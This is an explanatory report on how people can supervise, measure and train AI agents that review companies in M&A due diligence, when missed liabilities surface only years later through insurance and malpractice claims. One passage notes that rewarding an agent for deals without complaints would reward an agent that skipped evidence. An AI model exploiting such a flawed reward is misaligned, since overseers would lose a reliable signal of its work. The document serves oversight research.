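# Overseeing AI agents in due diligence when errors surface years later

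## What due diligence is, and why its errors appear late

Due diligence is the investigation a buyer makes of a company before purchasing it, to find its liabilities and check that it is worth the price. Lawyers, accountants and tax advisers do most of it by reading contracts, tax returns, employment agreements and court papers. AI agents, which are language-model systems that carry out multi-step tasks largely on their own, now do part of that reading. Their mistakes are hard to learn from because the buyer may not discover an overlooked debt for years, if ever. By then, the same advisers have used the agent on many other deals, and its developer has probably replaced the model. In the meantime, people still have to supervise, test and train these agents.

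### From term sheet to closing

An acquisition begins with a rough agreement between buyer and seller on the price, the form of payment and the confidentiality of their talks, which they record in a term sheet of a few pages. By the time the deal happens, an acquisition agreement of several hundred pages has replaced the term sheet, and diligence shapes most of the added material. Pereyra (2026) describes this process in *Extending Legal Agent Bench to M&A Due Diligence*, written for Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms.

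The seller opens a data room, a collection of documents that often runs to hundreds or thousands of files. Specialists in tax, employment, intellectual property and other fields review it quickly, then ask for missing papers and interview key people at the target, the company for sale. Some problems sit in a single clause, such as a large customer's right to cancel its contract if the company changes hands. Others involve a document missing from the data room, such as the lease for an office the company occupies. The hardest problems to spot appear only when a reader considers several documents together.

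The specialists' findings go into a diligence memorandum, which the buyer's negotiators use to decide what to ask for. They may seek a lower price, buy selected assets instead of the whole company, or demand further guarantees from the seller or consents from third parties before the deal goes through. The memorandum also affects which known problems the seller lists as exceptions and what the buyer plans to repair afterwards. The parties then sign the agreement, and the purchase takes effect at closing, which can happen at the same time or later. *Announcing the ABA's 2025 Private Target Mergers & Acquisitions Deal Points Study*, by Pearlman and Paterno, summarises the American Bar Association's sample of 139 agreements, in which 42 deals were signed and closed at the same time and 97 closed later.

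### Who pays when something was wrong

A representation is the seller's contractual statement that something about the company is true, for instance that its accounts follow generally accepted accounting principles. If the statement is false, the seller has breached it. McDermott, Ahmad and Small stress in *Representations and Warranties Insurance* that the date matters, because a representation generally describes the company as it stood at closing. A representation that no major customer has announced it will leave is false if one gave notice the day before closing, but not if it gave notice the day after. The seller can also list exceptions in disclosure schedules attached to the agreement. A seller who lists a threatened lawsuit there, and represents that the company faces no other litigation, is not in breach because of that lawsuit.

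An indemnity is the seller's promise to compensate the buyer for losses that a breach causes. It usually has a ceiling and an expiry date. Seyfarth's *2026 Middle Market M&A SurveyBook* (2026), a law firm's review of more than 160 agreements, reports that in deals without insurance, the median ceiling was 10% of the price and the general representations lasted a median of 15 months. In 41% of the agreements in the Bar Association's sample, the seller gave no such protection because the representations did not survive closing.

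To back the seller's promise, a third party holds part of the price in escrow. The buyer draws on it for losses from a breach, and the seller receives whatever is left when the period ends. In Seyfarth's survey, the median escrow in uninsured deals was 10% of the price, held for 12 months. Fasken's *Private M&A Deal Trends to Watch* (2026), citing a study of more than 2,300 transactions by the deal-services firm SRS Acquiom, also reports 10% for uninsured deals in 2025, compared with 0.5% where the buyer had insurance.

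Representations and warranties insurance takes over most of this work. The buyer purchases a policy, and the insurer pays losses from breaches above a deductible, which National Law Review's *Managing Representation & Warranty Insurance Claims* (2026) puts at 0.5% to 1.0% of the deal's value. The buyer typically has three years to notify a claim on general representations, and six on taxes and on fundamental matters such as ownership of the shares. Such policies appear in 46% of the deals in the SRS Acquiom study and 62% of those in Seyfarth's. The insurer often has only a few days to decide, too few to investigate the target itself, so it questions the buyer about the buyer's review. The trade calls this "diligencing the diligence", McDermott and colleagues report. Policies exclude problems the deal team knew about, so the insurer pays mainly for problems the review missed, including those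 an agent missed.

### What AI agents do in a review today

Dealmakers have adopted AI most in due diligence. PE Professional's *Would You Let AI Buy a Company?* (2026) covers a March 2026 survey of 1,000 senior dealmakers in 27 countries. Diligence had the highest adoption, at 50%, while 45% of respondents wanted the decision to sign to stay exclusively human. Large firms are building their own systems. The US law firm Ropes & Gray is developing one with OpenAI to produce reports on individual issues in hours instead of days, with lawyers overseeing every stage, according to *Ropes & Gray develops OpenAI tool for deal diligence* (Sugue, 2026).

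Public descriptions of how such systems work internally are rarer. One of the fullest is *From Data Room to Report* (Hübers, Uedelhoven and colleagues, 2026), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS and the law firm GÖRG. It describes LEXI, a work in progress that splits the review into three stages, with lawyers involved between them.

LEXI first classifies each document as one of 72 types in 14 areas of law and business, and a lawyer can accept, change or reject the label. The confirmed label determines which questions the system then asks about the document, such as which country's law governs a contract. For each question, the model returns an answer, an explanation and word-for-word source passages with page numbers, and marks the answer as copied, inferred or not found. Software then looks for each quoted passage in the document and highlights it on the page. If it cannot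 find a passage, it highlights nothing, so the lawyer can see that the citation may be false. LEXI does not treat an answer as a reportable fact until a lawyer has reviewed it. In the last stage, the system drafts the report from the reviewed answers and the lawyers' comments and risk ratings, which the model may not alter. Lawyers then edit the draft.

Hübers and colleagues ran a small evaluation, testing classification on two data rooms from real German deals, with 76 and 73 documents. The strongest configuration, GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning, ranked the correct label first for 98.1% of documents in one room and 95.2% in the other. The smallest model without extended reasoning did so for 66.5% and 72.6%. For extraction, a human expert checked 41 answers and found them all correct, but did not compare the source passages. Even if those answers were independent random draws, a system with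 a true error rate of 7% would still get all 41 right about one time in twenty. Nobody has formally evaluated the report stage.

None of these tests measured how many problems a review with LEXI would miss. The lawyers' checkpoints are good at catching wrong answers, because the screen shows each answer next to its source. They offer much less protection against problems that no one thought to ask about, or that appear only when two documents are read together. Linking evidence across documents is still planned work for LEXI.

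### An example: sales tax that nobody collected

In a hypothetical case, a buyer pays $40 million for all the shares of a Nevada company that makes laboratory scales. For five years the company has shipped $2 million of scales a year to customers in California without charging them sales tax or filing a California return. Its managers did not know they had to. Since *South Dakota v. Wayfair*, a 2018 US Supreme Court decision, a state can require a seller with no premises there to collect its sales tax. Journal of Accountancy's *SALT implications of M&As* (SALT stands for state and local tax) notes that many companies have unknowingly run up such obligations. At a tax rate of 8%, the Nevada company owes $160,000 for each year, or $800,000 by closing, before interest and penalties.

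The buyer's AI agent reads the tax folder, finds the Nevada returns complete and correct, and reports no problem. A spreadsheet in the sales folder lists shipments to California, but the agent does not connect them with the absence of a California return. The supervising lawyer checks the agent's statements about Nevada, finds them all true, and signs off. Because the buyer acquired the shares, the company still owes the California tax, which a state auditor discovers three years after closing.

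The three-year delay is realistic only because the company never filed returns. California Revenue and Taxation Code's *Section 6487* (2023) gives the state about three years to bill a company that files returns and about eight to bill one that does not, which is long enough to cover the whole debt. If the company had filed returns but understated its sales without fraud, the state could by then have billed almost nothing from before closing, and the agent's error might never have surfaced. The delay also determines who pays. A typical escrow would have gone back to the seller two years earlier. A typical insurance policy would still cover taxes and, after a deductible of $200,000 to $400,000, would pay $400,000 to $600,000 of the $800,000.

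Four things coincide in this story that often come apart. The breach is the seller's: it represented that the company had filed every tax return the law required, and on the day of closing that was false, whoever did the review and however well. The missed issue is the agent's, because the spreadsheet and the gap in the returns were both there to find. The loss begins with the auditor's bill. Small changes to the facts separate the three:

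| Change to the example | Breach | Missed issue | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The seller removes the California sales from every record and lies when the buyer asks | Yes | No | Yes |
| The seller lists the California debt in the disclosure schedules, and the agent leaves it out of its report | No | Yes | Yes |
| No auditor looks before the time limit expires | Yes | Yes | No |

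The amounts also differ. After closing, the company still didn't charge its California customers tax, which adds $480,000 over three years. If the agent had reported the problem, the company could have started charging the tax at once. The $480,000 is therefore a cost of the missed issue, but hardly of the breach, because the seller's statement was about the company as it stood at closing.

The fourth is negligence, a legal judgement that the reviewer took less care than a competent reviewer would have taken in the same position. Missing an issue does not by itself prove negligence. If the buyer had tried to save money by telling its advisers to review only the Nevada taxes, they would have missed the debt without necessarily being negligent.

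### Why the feedback misleads

An overseer who hoped to learn from how deals turn out would face three separate problems with the feedback. The first is that it comes late, as in the example. Insurance and malpractice claims give a measure of the delay.

It is also incomplete, because many misses never surface. California's sales-tax agency, the CDTFA, writes in *Audits* (2023) that it generally audits accounts every three years, but Bloomberg Government's *California Business Deals Freeze When Tax Audits Enter Picture* (2025) describes a programme aimed at the biggest and most productive accounts. A small company that never registered could easily escape notice until the time limit passes. Other misses cost less than the insurance deductible, and the buyer pays for them without asking who made the error.

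The third defect is that the review itself influences which outcomes anyone sees. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) illustrates it with lending, where a bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan. Similarly, a buyer who walks away from a deal learns little about whether the warning was right. If the deal goes ahead, the parties act on the warning. *Sales tax due diligence identifies and mitigates risk* (2025), by the US accounting firm Plante Moran, lists a buyer's options for handling a sales-tax problem: pay less, hold more in escrow, obtain a specific indemnity, or have the seller settle with the state through a voluntary disclosure agreement. A settlement with the state confirms that the debt was real, but a price cut does not, because a seller may accept one over a false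 alarm to avoid losing the buyer.

Waiting longer helps with missed issues that surface late, but not with those that never surface. Let F(t) be the probability that a missed issue has come to light within t years of closing. F rises slowly because many issues surface late, and it levels off below 1 because some never do. While F is still rising, a deal with no reported problems is censored, meaning that any error in it may not have had time to appear. This is true of a deal that closed 18 months ago without a complaint, so recording it as a success would be premature.

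An overseer most wants to know an agent's recall, the share of the issues present that its review finds. Suppose that 100 target companies owe serious back taxes and an agent reports 80 of them, so its recall is 80%. The buyers abandon or repair those 80 deals. The other 20 close, and within three years auditors uncover five of the debts. An overseer who compares the agent's reports with the known misses computes 80/(80 + 5), or 94%. A colleague who looks only at debts that auditors uncovered after closing sees five, none of which the agent reported, and computes a recall of zero. Both did the arithmetic correctly, but neither figure is the true recall. The other 15 missed debts have not surfaced, and nobody can yet tell which of them ever will.

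Medicine has the same problem when a treatment decision determines whether doctors ever observe a patient's recovery. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) warns that scoring a model only on patients with known outcomes can bias the result, and uses experts' guesses for the rest. A buyer could do the same for abandoned deals by asking a tax specialist whether the debt was probably real. This would be faster than waiting for an audit, but the answer would be the specialist's opinion.

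### Three jobs that need the truth

The most urgent job is deciding whether to rely on this review now. The buyer of the scale-maker has to decide before closing, when the deal's results can't yet be audited, so the only help available is another look at the evidence. That costs money, so someone has to choose what to re-examine. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) studies that choice for a stream of AI decisions. The aim is to call in an expert as seldom as possible while keeping the share of errors that escape audit below a limit the user sets, with feedback only on the decisions the expert examines. In diligence the expert can make mistakes too. For example, a second lawyer who opens only the tax folder will overlook the same spreadsheet.

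Measuring how good the agent is requires a fair sample of deals with known answers, rather than the truth about any particular deal. The measurement can in principle wait for those answers, but if they take three years to arrive, few people will still be using the agent. Test data rooms with planted issues provide answers immediately, but the planted issues may not resemble real ones.

Training the next agent takes far more graded cases than measurement does, and bad grades do more harm in training. Random errors in the grades mostly slow learning, but systematic errors train the agent to do the wrong thing. If the developer counts every deal without a complaint after a year as a success, an agent that overlooked the California sales earns the same reward as one that checked them and found no tax owed. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses a weaker but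 reliable signal for settings where no single expert can supply the right answer. Experts identify answers that are definitely wrong within their own narrow specialities. A sales-tax specialist could not certify the whole review of the scale-maker, but could reject the finding of "no tax problem" on the day the agent produced it, if also given the sales spreadsheet.

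## Insurance and malpractice claims: how late errors surface

Insurers have the best records of when problems come to light after a purchase. Deal insurers know when each buyer reported a breached representation, so their figures give a fairly good picture of how quickly reported breaches surfaced. Malpractice insurers know when clients complained about their lawyers. Those complaints are more direct evidence of the reviewer's own errors, but the main American tables don't show how long clients took to complain.

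### When buyers report a breach

For its 2026 study, the insurance broker Aon measured how long after closing its clients reported claims under representations and warranties policies. It used policies from 2012 to 2022 whose cover for general representations has expired, so late claims have had time to arrive. Buyers reported 49% of the claims within 12 months of closing and 51% after that, including 24% after more than 24 months. Insurers have paid Aon's clients nearly $700 million on claims reported after the first year. Cover for taxes usually runs for six years, so a 2022 policy could still produce a tax claim in 2028, which would slightly lower the 49% share.

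Fasken's *Trends in Representations and Warranties Insurance (RWI) in North American Private M&A* summarises an earlier study that found almost the same split but used shorter intervals. Buyers made 51% of their claims in the first year, 20% between months 12 and 18, 7% between months 18 and 24, and 22% after month 24. About 18% of policies in that study had produced a claim. These figures imply that a deal with no claim by month 12 still has about a 10% chance of producing one. If there is still no claim by month 18, the chance is about 6%, a third of the original 18%.

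Late claims usually start with an outsider, such as a tax authority opening an audit or customers or employees bringing a class action, and the buyer cannot control when this happens. Among claims that Aon's clients reported after the first year, 23% concerned compliance with laws, 21% tax and 13% financial statements.

However, a type of claim can be common among late claims without being especially likely to come late. Compliance made up 20% of all claims in the study Fasken summarises, but 28% of those made after the first year. If both percentages describe the same policies, about 70% of compliance claims came after the first year. The same arithmetic gives a little under half for tax, nearly 60% for financial statements and under 40% for material contracts. An overseer who judged an agent only on first-year claims would therefore underestimate the share of its mistakes that involve compliance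 and overestimate the share that involve contracts.

Claims Journal, citing a 2026 study by the broker Marsh, reports that Marsh's clients notified insurers of 289 new claims in 2025 and received more than $412 million. For the first time, most of the paid losses came from claims reported over a year after closing. A few large claims can shift that share, since claims above $20 million were under 8% of those paid but about 43% of the money. Aon's split is the better guide to how often errors surface late because it counts every claim equally.

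The insurer Tokio Marine HCC reports a much sharper shift towards late claims. In its *TMHCC TRI Claims Report 2025* (2025), claims made in the first year of a policy fall from over 65% of those received in 2021 to a little over 20% in 2024. Claims made after month 36 rise from under 10% historically to around 20% in 2023 and 2024. Part of the change may be real, as the company mentions longer cover, closer regulation, and tax authorities catching up on work that the pandemic delayed.

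But these percentages group claims by the year they arrived, so they also change with the number of policies sold. Suppose buyers always make half their claims in the first year, a quarter in the second and a quarter in the third. The policies an insurer sells in a normal year eventually produce 100 claims, and those it sells in a single boom year produce 200. In the boom year, the insurer receives 100 first-year claims and 50 older ones, so 67% are first-year claims. Two years later, it receives 50 first-year claims and 75 older ones, so the share falls to 40%, even though buyers are claiming as quickly as before. Deal-making boomed in 2021 and then slowed, which could explain a good part of Tokio Marine HCC's trend. Aon's figures largely avoid the problem because they follow the same policies until the general cover ends.

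### From discovery to notice

The date of a claim is later than the date on which the buyer learned of the problem. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler asked 149 executives about this gap in 2020, including buyers, insurers and brokers. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Getting Paid*, buyers often discover a breach six to 18 months after closing and then wait before telling the insurer:

| Time from discovery to notice | Share of claims |
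|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 14% |
| 3–6 months | 41% |
| 7–9 months | 26% |
| 10–12 months | 17% |
| Over 12 months | 2% |

The average wait is about six months, taking the middle of each range. Some buyers wait to see whether the loss will exceed the retention (the policy's deductible). Others want to settle with the seller first, or worry about the cost of pursuing a claim. The policy's terms can also affect the timing, because the retention typically falls from 1% of the company's value to 0.5% after 12 or 18 months. A loss of 0.7% may become worth claiming only after that drop.

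An overseer with access to the buyer could therefore learn of many errors about six months before they appear in the insurance data. But unless the buyer agrees to share what it finds, the people who built or supervised the agent may learn of them much later or not at all, even if the insurer has paid a claim. Insurers typically take another six to 18 months to pay after a claim, settlements are often confidential, and many policies send disputes to private arbitration.

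Small errors are especially likely to be missing from insurance payment records, because insurers don't pay for losses that fall within the retention. Asked whether their claims had stayed entirely within the retention, 71% of respondents said yes. Lowenstein Sandler describes this figure in one place as covering all of a respondent's claims and in another as at least one, so it is not a reliable rate. Either way, an overseer who counts only insurance payments will miss many breaches that buyers reported.

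### What malpractice records add

A deal insurer asks whether the seller's statement was false, but has less reason to ask whether a careful reviewer would have noticed. Malpractice insurers have more reason to ask that, because they pay when a lawyer's negligence harms a client.

The main US source is the American Bar Association's *Profile of Legal Malpractice Claims*, which it compiles every four years from insurers' figures. The 2008–2011 edition has two tables about time, one covering the period from the error to the closing of the insurer's file and the other the period from the file's opening to its closing. Neither gives the time from error to claim. The 2012–2015 edition, which *Malpractice Claims* (Wright and Clarke 2018) reviews, and the 2016–2019 edition, which Legal News describes, have the same two tables.

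The Association sells the profiles as books, and free summaries omit most of the timing figures. Swiss Re Corporate Solutions, one of the contributing insurers, summarizes the newest edition in *ABA Profile of Legal Malpractice Claims Study 2020-2023* but gives no timing figures. Insurers closed more files within six months of the error in 2012 to 2015 than before, according to ABA Journal's *ABA study suggests legal malpractice insurers are settling sooner*.

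The time from error to closed file includes both the time the client takes to complain and the time the insurer takes to deal with the complaint, so a shorter total does not mean that clients noticed errors sooner. The chair of the committee behind the study linked the faster closings to earlier settlement. *Changes in Legal Malpractice Claims Profile Reflects a Stabilizing Economy* (Fyman, 2016) reports another explanation from the actuary Susan Forray, that insurers could handle each claim faster because they had fewer to process.

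In principle, subtraction could give the missing average time between error and claim. If files closed on average 40 months after the error and 15 months after opening, that average would be 25 months. Both starting averages would have to cover the same claims. *Liability Insurer Data as a Window on Lawyers' Professional Liability* (Baker and Swedloff, 2015) reports that the number of claims varies considerably from one part of the profiles to another, because some insurers' records did not fit the Association's categories. Even a sound average would not give the share of errors that surface by month 12 or month 36, which an overseer needs.

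Missouri publishes more about what went wrong but no more about timing. Missouri Department of Commerce & Insurance's *Legal Malpractice Report 2023* covers 1,377 claims that insurers closed from 2014 to 2023, of which 455, or 33%, led to a payment. The categories nearest to diligence are these:

| Category | Claims closed | Claims paid | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged error: inadequate investigation | 101 | 42 | $194,266 |
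| Activity: investigation other than litigation | 45 | 10 | $308,100 |
| Area of law: corporate and business organisation | 53 | 12 | $197,586 |
| Area of law: business transactions and commercial law | 49 | 24 | $264,081 |
| All claims | 1,377 | 455 | $164,478 |

The rows overlap because the state classifies every claim by error, activity and area of law. Its breakdowns by error and activity add up to 1,371 claims, six fewer than the headline total. "Inadequate investigation" also covers far more than acquisitions, such as a personal-injury lawyer's failure to trace a witness. Its payment rate of 42% is above the average for all claims, but 101 claims in ten years, from every area of law, are weak evidence about diligence in particular. The claims also cannot be used to measure delay, because a closed claim may come from an incident in any earlier period, according to a footnote in the Missouri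 Department of Commerce & Insurance's *2020 Missouri Legal Malpractice Insurance Report* (2021).

Inadequate investigation accounts for a similar share of claims elsewhere. In Baker and Swedloff's figures, it was between 6% and 10% in every national profile from 1985 to 2011. Lawyers Mutual of Kentucky's *2024 LMICK Annual Claims Report* (2024) gives 8.22% for the Bar Association's 2019 data and 12.73% for Kentucky in 2023.

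England has a table of delays. The Solicitors Indemnity Fund, which insured all solicitors in England and Wales from 1987 to 2000 and continued to handle older risks afterwards, analysed about 111,000 claims made up to 2016. Passmore, in *Reflecting on Solicitors Professional Indemnity Insurance (PII)*, presents the results. For commercial work, the cumulative shares are:

| Years of delay | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
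|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of claims | 16% | 39% | 56% | 69% | 77% | 84% | 93% |
| Share of their value | 11% | 30% | 49% | 63% | 74% | 83% | 93% |

The second row lags the first, so the more expensive claims tended to arrive later. Claims also seem to arrive more slowly than in Aon's data, perhaps because a client has to discover the problem, trace it to the lawyer and decide to complain. But Passmore does not say when the delay starts. His related slides concern run-off, the cover a law firm keeps after it shuts down, so the delay may be measured from the firm's closure instead of from the error. "Commercial" also includes much besides acquisitions. The table is good evidence that claims against lawyers can take many years to arrive, but it does not establish how long diligence errors take to surface.

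### Whose errors the records leave out

Big law firms handle most large acquisitions but are largely missing from the American Bar Association's data. Baker and Swedloff explain that the participating insurers mainly cover solo lawyers and small firms, and that the group of insurers changes between editions. Attorney at Law Magazine's *The Risky Business of Transactions, Deals and Transfers of Wealth* makes the same point about the 2020 to 2023 edition, although the share of claims in the data involving firms with more than 500 lawyers has grown from 4.62% to 11.10%.

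Deal work appears to matter more in claims against larger firms. Baker and Swedloff studied the annual reports of ALAS, a mutual insurer for medium and large firms. Litigation produced about 40% of its claims, but most of the money went to claims from transactional work, especially general corporate work. Attorney at Law Magazine describes a list of 83 publicly reported settlements and verdicts above $20 million since the mid-1980s, 29 of which involved transactional or corporate work. However, the list attributes only nine of the 83 to mistakes alone and three more to mistakes combined with something else, compared with 39 to dishonest clients alone. Most of even the largest payments against law firms therefore arose from something other than a missed issue.

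Claims on deal insurance have a similar weakness, because some concern breaches that no reviewer could have found, as when the scale-maker's seller removes the California sales from the records. Neither Aon nor Tokio Marine HCC reports how many claims a competent review could have prevented. Some notices do not involve a confirmed breach. Tokio Marine HCC classifies half of its late tax notices from Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2023 and 2024 as "routine", and notes that some buyers may report ordinary audits without waiting for them to escalate.

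Payment is also an imperfect test of error. Insurers closed 82% of the claims in the latest national profile without paying, and Baker and Swedloff point out that the profiles include no assessment of whether claims had merit. A client with a good case may give up because the loss is small, and an insurer may pay a weak claim because fighting it would cost more.

These records omit errors that nobody noticed, and how many go unnoticed depends partly on whether buyers look for them. Tokio Marine HCC received fewer claims in 2020 and 2021, and suggests this was because companies were trying to stay stable during the pandemic rather than auditing what they had bought. An agent that did its reviews shortly before such a period could appear more accurate than it was.

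### Rules that stop the count

Contracts, policies and statutes all set dates after which a buyer has little reason to report an error. Fasken reports that representations in Canadian private deals survive for 12 months or less in 26% of deals, up to 18 months in another 24%, up to 24 months in 30%, and longer in 7%. If an uninsured buyer's problems surface on the schedule in the study Fasken summarises, 51% would surface within 12 months and 71% within 18. Problems that surface after the survival period can still cost the buyer money, but they produce no claim under the contract.

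Fasken's lawyers see more claims after insured deals than after uninsured ones. They suggest that insured buyers may review less thoroughly and receive broader representations, but also that claiming on a policy is cheaper than suing and less awkward when the seller still works with the business. An overseer therefore could not tell from claim rates alone whether an agent used on insured deals reviewed less well than one used on uninsured deals.

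The three-year limit on general representations also cuts off Aon's data. Aon's 49% is a share of the claims that buyers made in time, so it excludes general breaches that surfaced in the fourth year.

Malpractice law has its own time limits, which vary by place. New York Appellate Digest's *Cause of Action for Legal Malpractice Accrues When Malpractice Is Committed* reports that in New York, the time to sue starts when the lawyer makes the error, not when the client learns of it. The client in that case sued over tax advice after losing a dispute with the tax authority, and was too late. In a South Dakota Supreme Court case, a law firm relied on a three-year statute of repose, a deadline that generally runs from the act, whether or not anyone has discovered the harm. If the buyer of the scale-maker had faced such a deadline, its time to sue would have run out before the auditor arrived.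 PLUS (2023), a professional-liability insurance association, describes a case in which a two-year time limit instead started once the client had reason to suspect a claim.

Legal deadlines make it hard to tell from claims data when errors surface. In England, clients generally have six years to sue for professional negligence, and law firms that close must have at least six years of run-off cover. About 90% of run-off claims arrive within those six years, according to New Law Journal's *Goodbye to SIF?* (2021). Most errors may surface by then, or the rules may prevent clients from claiming later. *Next steps on the Solicitors Indemnity Fund (SIF) and consumer protection* (2022), by the regulator, the SRA, concludes that negligence emerging more than six years after a firm closes poses material risks to a small number of consumers.

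### Estimating claims that have not arrived yet

Insurers have to set money aside for claims they have not yet received. Missouri's regulator includes an estimate of these "incurred-but-not-reported" claims in its definition of an insurer's losses. An overseer can use the same technique to judge an agent before all the claims have been reported.

The simplest version, which actuaries call the chain-ladder method, assumes that new claims will arrive with the same delays as old ones. Suppose an agent has reviewed deals that closed in three successive years, with these cumulative numbers of claims:

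| Year of closing | By month 12 | By month 24 | Final count |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 38 | 50 |
| Second | 24 | 38 | Not yet known |
| Third | 12 | Not yet known | Not yet known |

A development factor is the number of claims at one age divided by the number at an earlier age, for the same deals. Deals from two years have reached month 24, so the factor from month 12 to month 24 is (38 + 38)/(25 + 24), or 1.551. Only the first year's deals have a final count, which gives a factor of 50/38, or 1.316, from month 24 to the end. Multiplying the two gives 2.041. The third year's 12 claims should grow to 12 × 2.041, or about 24, with about 12 still to come.

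These invented numbers follow Aon's pattern, in which 49% of claims arrive by month 12 and 76% by month 24. Once the pattern is known, dividing 12 by 0.49 is a shortcut that also gives about 24. Even if the pattern holds exactly, random variation in when and how often claims arrive gives this estimate a 95% range of about 15 to 35.

For a new agent with no claims yet, the method gives an implausible estimate of zero eventual claims, because zero divided by 0.49 is zero. The Bornhuetter–Ferguson method, another standard actuarial tool, avoids this by starting from an expected rate. If 18% of 150 deals should eventually produce claims, that makes 27 claims, of which 51%, or about 14, should arrive after month 12. An agent with no claims at month 12 would get an estimate of 14, and one with 12 claims an estimate of 26. These estimates are sensible for an insurer setting aside money but less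 useful for judging the agent, because the 14 future claims are estimated entirely from experience with other reviewers.

Deals of different ages can be combined into one estimate. Suppose an agent has reviewed 300 deals that are now 12 months old, 200 that are 24 months old and 100 whose claims are all in. Weighting each deal by the share of its claims that should have arrived by now gives 300 × 0.49 + 200 × 0.76 + 100, the equivalent of 399 fully observed deals. If there have been 48 claims, the estimated final rate is 48/399, or 12%. Dividing by all 600 deals would give 8%, which understates the rate because many of the deals are recent. Tokio Marine HCC's average shows a smaller effect of the same kind, with claims on 16% of its policies from 2013 to 2024 but 18% when the recent years are left out.

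All these methods estimate the claims that buyers will eventually make. They cannot estimate how many errors will never lead to one.

### How many deals a comparison needs

Suppose 15% of the deals that agent A reviews will eventually produce a claim, compared with 10% for agent B. An overseer who doesn't know these rates wants enough deals to detect the difference. The usual standard is a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning that it would raise a false alarm 5% of the time if the agents were equal and would detect the assumed difference 80% of the time. The number of deals needed for each agent is approximately

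n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two claim rates. At month 12, only 49% of the claims have arrived, so the visible rates are 7.35% and 4.9%. Both the rates and the gap between them are smaller, and the test needs more deals:

| When the overseer compares the agents | Agent A's visible rate | Agent B's visible rate | Deals needed per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
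| Month 12 | 7.35% | 4.9% | About 1,500 |
| Month 24 | 11.4% | 7.6% | About 930 |
| After all claims are in | 15% | 10% | About 680 |

Scaling up the early counts does not help, because dividing both agents' claims by 0.49 restores the five-point gap but magnifies the random variation by the same factor.

Comparing early saves less time than it seems to, because the extra deals take time to collect. If each agent reviews 500 deals a year, collecting 1,500 takes three years, and the last deals need another year to reach month 12. Collecting 680 takes about 16 months, and the claims take about three more years to arrive. Either way, the answer comes after four years or a little longer. Few organisations could supply even that many deals. Marsh, one of the largest brokers, received 289 claims from all its clients worldwide in 2025.

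The example also assumes that the agents account for the whole difference in claims. Suppose instead that 10% of deals lead to claims over breaches that no reviewer could have found. Agent A's misses lead to claims on another 5%, for a total of 15%. Agent B misses half as many issues, so its total is 12.5%. The same formula now requires nearly 3,000 deals per agent, even after all the claims are in. Tokio Marine HCC has handled just over 500 claims at an average rate of 16%. This implies that it has written a little over 3,000 policies in total since 2013, about half of what this comparison needs for both agents.

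The two agents would also have to work on similar deals. Tokio Marine HCC's claim rate is 21% in North America but 14% in Asia-Pacific, a wider gap than the one between the agents in the first example. Deal size also matters, since deals under $100 million make up 34% of Aon's deals but 41% of its claims. Assigning deals to the agents at random would address this, if clients agreed. Without random assignment, a larger sample would only make the overseer more confident in an answer that might be wrong.

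### When past delays mislead

Development factors work only if new errors surface on the same schedule as past ones. AI review could change that schedule, because an agent may be better at preventing some errors than others. For example, a group of deals might have produced 100 claims after human review, 49 of them in the first year. An agent that is much better than human reviewers at checking contracts but no better at spotting regulatory problems might prevent 30 of the first-year claims and none of the later ones. That leaves 19 early claims and 51 late ones. At month 12, the overseer would divide 19 by 0.49 and predict 39 claims in all, a 61% fall, when the true total would be 70, a 30% fall.

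Forecasts can also be too high. Buyers may use AI to search a company's records after buying it, and so find problems sooner. If 70 of 100 eventual claims arrived in the first year instead of 49, applying the old factor would give a forecast of 143 claims. These searches would also uncover some problems that would otherwise have stayed hidden, so the number of claims would rise even if the original reviews were no worse than before.

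Closer review has apparently changed the mix of claims before. Tokio Marine HCC used to receive a series of claims over employment breaches in Australia. Underwriters and lawyers began to examine employment more closely during diligence, and those claims have declined since 2020. The company attributes the decline to the extra scrutiny, although its figures cannot rule out other causes.

An overseer can reduce the problem by estimating separate factors for tax, contracts, compliance and accounts, though smaller categories make each factor less certain. The overseer can also compare agents on deals from the same months, when buyers were searching with similar tools. The most direct check is whether the new agent's claims grow between month 12 and month 24 as the old factor predicts, but that takes two years from closing.

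## Acquisitions in which a missed liability appeared later

Insurance records count errors found late but contain little about the reviews that missed them. Lawsuits and regulators' investigations give more detail about individual deals. In three well-known purchases, Marriott bought a hotel group with hackers already inside its network, Hewlett-Packard bought a software company with false financial accounts, and JPMorgan bought a start-up with invented customers. Years of litigation have established much of what was wrong with these companies, but much less about what the reviewers should have done differently.

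### Marriott and Starwood

Marriott signed its agreement to buy Starwood in November 2015 and closed the purchase on 23 September 2016, after about eleven months of due diligence. Hackers had been in Starwood's network since July 2014. Marriott noticed them only on 7 September 2018, when a security tool flagged an unusual query in Starwood's reservation database. Investigators needed ten more weeks to establish that files the hackers had deleted contained guests' personal information. The Delaware opinion *Firemen's Retirement System of St. Louis v. Sorenson* (Will, 2021) sets out most of this timeline.

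The reviewers had a warning five days after signing, when Starwood disclosed a separate attack on the payment systems of 54 hotels. The FTC, the US consumer-protection regulator, alleges in *In the Matter of Marriott International, Inc* that weak firewalls, outdated software and missing login checks contributed to that attack, and that Marriott examined these failures before closing. After the larger breach came to light, investigators found similar weaknesses. Marriott therefore had good reason to think Starwood's security was poor, but apparently had no evidence that an intruder was still in its systems.

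The reviewers could have asked Starwood to let specialists search its servers for intruders. Starwood could have refused, or the search might have failed. Marriott controlled the network for almost two years after closing without finding the hackers, so a review with less access could easily have missed them too. A search specifically for intruders would have had a better chance.

Some of what Marriott learned may not have reached the people deciding on the deal. Shareholders who sued the directors alleged that the board ordered no specific review of Starwood's cybersecurity and that an internal report on missing protections for card data did not reach the board before closing. These allegations are compatible with the FTC's account, because staff can carry out a review that directors did not order. Neither account was tested at trial, because Marriott settled with the FTC and Will dismissed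 the shareholders' case.

On this evidence, Marriott's staff probably knew about the weak security, and the company went ahead with the acquisition anyway. The intrusion was a missed issue only if the reviewers could realistically have searched for it, and the main rulings don't settle whether they could.

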